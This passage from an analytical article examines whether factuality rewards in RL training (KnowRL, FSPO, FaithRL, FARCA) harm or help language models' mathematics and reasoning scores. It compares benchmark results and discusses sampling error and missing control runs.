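Adding the factual term to the format term raised both scores, but adding it to the format and answer terms lowered both. The second comparison is more relevant because KnowRL uses all three terms. Neither comparison is strong evidence, since the AIME score with the full reward ranged from 30.00 to 43.33, a difference of four problems, across GRPO and three related training algorithms.

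The same caution applies to comparisons between fact-checking models. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised the GPQA score from 36.87 to 38.38, a difference of three questions. Ren and colleagues read this as a possible subtle trade-off between strict fact-checking and reasoning.

Their last reasoning test, OlympiadBench, contains competition and exam problems in mathematics and physics. The average score rose from 7.23% to 7.58% for the 7B DeepSeek model and from 4.65% to 5.75% for Skywork. The DeepSeek model's gain came entirely from Chinese exam physics, where its score rose from 7.83% to 11.30%. Its average across the other four parts fell from 7.1% to 6.7%. These scores are strangely low for a model that got 92.8% on MATH-500 when Li and Ng tested it. Many of its OlympiadBench outputs may have been cut off, or marked wrong because of their format. If so, the test is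 a poor measure of reasoning.

### Why did FSPO's mathematics scores rise so much?

FSPO's gains in mathematics look much more impressive. Li and Ng report that Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500 and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On AIME 2025, it went from solving one problem to solving four.

These figures are weak evidence about the factuality reward, because the model also trained on about 8,500 mathematics problems and its scores are compared with those of the untrained model. Training on those problems, for which FSPO uses ordinary GRPO, can produce a large gain without any factuality reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 22.6 points on MATH-500 when Xie and colleagues trained it on the mathematics problems alone. FSPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by almost the same amount, from 51.6 to 74.7.

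The base model's larger rise of about 40 points also reflects its low starting point. It began 15.9 points behind the Instruct version and finished 0.8 points ahead. It probably learned some things the Instruct version could already do, such as how to present an answer.

The fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on the same mixture of questions. Li and Ng plot both methods for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and FSPO stays ahead on MATH-500 as training proceeds. This is the best evidence in their paper that the factuality reward doesn't harm math performance, but it comes from one model, and they don't give a number for the gap.

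Li and Ng also varied the number of factual questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 was similar with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions but fell with 8,000. They suggest that more factual training may reduce mathematical ability. A simpler possibility is that the model trained on less mathematics. If the mathematics set stayed the same size, its share of the mixture fell from 81% with 2,000 factual questions to 52% with 8,000. Li and Ng compare the runs by training step, so the run with 8,000 factual questions would have covered fewer mathematics problems by the same step. Running plain GRPO on the enlarged mixture would show whether the reward or the mixture caused the drop.

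### Five methods on the same two models

Xie and colleagues compared their method, FARCA, with several others on two 3-billion-parameter models. For every method, they trained the models on the same mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. The table also includes the mathematics-only run. FaithRL here refers to the method from Gui and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B: TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
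|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.41 | 32.20 | 65.96 | 22.93 | 27.20 | 60.42 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 18.12 | 54.80 | 77.18 | 14.20 | 42.60 | 74.22 |
| GRPO, mixture | 42.59 | 53.22 | 75.82 | 35.62 | 41.20 | 73.31 |
| KnowRL | 41.98 | 51.80 | 75.59 | 34.88 | 41.00 | 72.48 |
| FSPO | 35.49 | 36.20 | 72.10 | 30.05 | 40.40 | 70.36 |
| FaithRL | 43.32 | 53.80 | 76.12 | 35.74 | 41.80 | 73.92 |
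| FARCA | 45.41 | 63.20 | 84.46 | 39.05 | 47.80 | 78.24 |

The effect of the training mixture is easiest to see in the two GRPO rows. Adding factual questions lowered the mathematics scores by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Each of these drops is within the sampling error of a difference between two scores, which is about 3 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on GSM8K, but all four go the same way. A small cost is therefore plausible, and it comes from the questions, since the reward covered only format and answers in both runs. (The score of 53.22 isn't a whole number of MATH-500's 500 problems, so it may be an average or a misprint.)

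Plain GRPO on the mixture also did better than two of the fact-checking methods, KnowRL and FSPO. Xie and colleagues tested both models on four hallucination benchmarks and four mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO scored higher in 27 of the 32 comparisons. Most of the differences from KnowRL are small enough to be due to chance, so KnowRL seems to have made little difference. FSPO did worse on both factuality and mathematics, so its results show no trade-off between the two.

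FSPO's MATH-500 score of 36.20 with Qwen seems unlikely to be a fair measure of the method. It is only 4 points above the untrained model and 17 below GRPO. FSPO handles mathematics problems exactly as GRPO does, so its factuality reward could have lowered the score only indirectly, through what the model learned from the factual questions. With Llama, FSPO was less than a point behind GRPO on the same test. The result also contradicts the curves from Li and Ng, in which FSPO was ahead. A poorly tuned run is a more likely explanation than a general fault in the method.

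Gui and colleagues also found that models trained with KnowRL or FSPO gave fewer correct responses than those trained with GRPO. Two separate teams have now reported this, but each was testing rivals to its own method and had less reason to tune them carefully. Gui and colleagues also reran FSPO with a training batch size of 128 instead of the original 8.

The five methods trained on the mixture rank in the same order in all six columns, with FARCA first, followed by FaithRL, GRPO, KnowRL and FSPO. Methods with higher TruthfulQA scores therefore also did better in mathematics, whereas they should have tended to do worse if checking facts reduced reasoning ability. This could also be because some runs simply trained better than others and improved at everything.

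### Where does FARCA's lead in mathematics come from?

FARCA beat the mathematics-only run on MATH-500 by 8.4 points with Qwen and 5.2 with Llama. On GSM8K, it led by 7.3 points with Qwen and 4.0 with Llama. The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain these leads, since the GSM8K lead with Qwen is nearly five times the expected error. But Xie and colleagues trained both runs on the same mathematics problems with standard GRPO, so the extra skill in mathematics would have to come from the 2,000 factual questions in FARCA's training.

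The experiments with parts of FARCA removed don't identify a cause.

| Version of FARCA (Qwen2.5-3B) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.20 | 84.46 |
| Whole sentences share the average credit of their claims | 61.00 | 82.87 |
| Every verdict has a weight of 1 | 61.40 | 82.26 |
| Each score becomes −1, 0 or +1 | 62.80 | 83.85 |

Each reduced version still beat mathematics-only training by at least 6 points on MATH-500. The version with shared credit is the closest to FSPO, yet it scored 61.00 and FSPO scored 36.20. The lead must therefore come from something that all four versions have in common and the baselines lack. This could be the factual feedback itself or an unnoticed difference in software, settings or grading.

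One more run could distinguish between these explanations. Setting every claim's weight to zero in FARCA's formulas removes the factual reward and leaves each token with its ordinary advantage, which is plain GRPO on the mixture. A run of FARCA's code with zero weights should therefore score about 53 on MATH-500. If it scored about 61, the setup would explain most of the lead.

#### Can checking facts improve mathematics?

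There is some evidence that factuality rewards can improve reasoning. Gui and colleagues trained their models only on questions with documents, then tested them on mathematics. The model trained with FaithRL answered 86.9% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 72.3% for GRPO, and 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 46.6%. They suggest that the model learned a general tendency to make each step contribute to the answer.

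The two tests support that idea to different degrees. On GSM8K, almost all of the difference came from fewer wrong answers. On MATH-500, FaithRL solved 35 more problems than GRPO, but it also refused 23 fewer (8 compared with 31), so about two-thirds of the gain could come from attempting problems that the GRPO model declined. That gain is still useful, because the problems have answers. But it means that training with refusals can lower a model's mathematics score without making the model worse at mathematics.

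FaithRL's traces were also shorter, with about 4.2 steps per MATH-500 problem compared with 6.4 for GRPO. Shorter reasoning evidently didn't lower its score relative to GRPO. But the results don't include the untrained model, so it's unclear whether FaithRL made the model better at math or only avoided a loss that GRPO caused.

When Xie and colleagues ran FaithRL themselves, its lead over GRPO on GSM8K and MATH-500 shrank to 0.3–0.6 points across the two models. Their training mixture was mostly mathematics, which may have left less for a general habit to add. The transfer may therefore matter mainly for models that get no mathematics training. However, FARCA had its large lead after training on that same mixture.

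### Independent tests and larger models

Nobody without a competing method appears to have tested whether these rewards affect performance in mathematics or science. The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark with only factual questions and long written answers, so it doesn't settle the question. Some of their KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals, though, and it would be worth testing whether a collapsed model also refuses science and mathematics problems. If it does, the loss of reasoning ability would be severe, and a score from one successful run would not reveal it.

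The largest model with published mathematics and science scores for any of these four methods is the 14B one that Ren and colleagues trained. In one run of each test, it got eight more questions right on GPQA and one fewer on AIME. Li and Ng say computing costs kept them from trying FSPO on 14B or 32B models. Leading models are far more capable and may have more reasoning ability to lose. A 3B model that solves at most one AIME problem before training can hardly get worse, so the hardest tests can reveal a loss only in stronger models.

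A replication would also need roughly 10,000 independent answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point loss from a starting score of about 45%. On GPQA Diamond, that means about 50 runs of the test instead of five, and the result would still apply only to those 198 questions. It would be better to use several large test sets and compare each method with plain GRPO trained on the same data. Each method would also need several training runs, because repeated tests of one trained model can't show how much the training itself varies.
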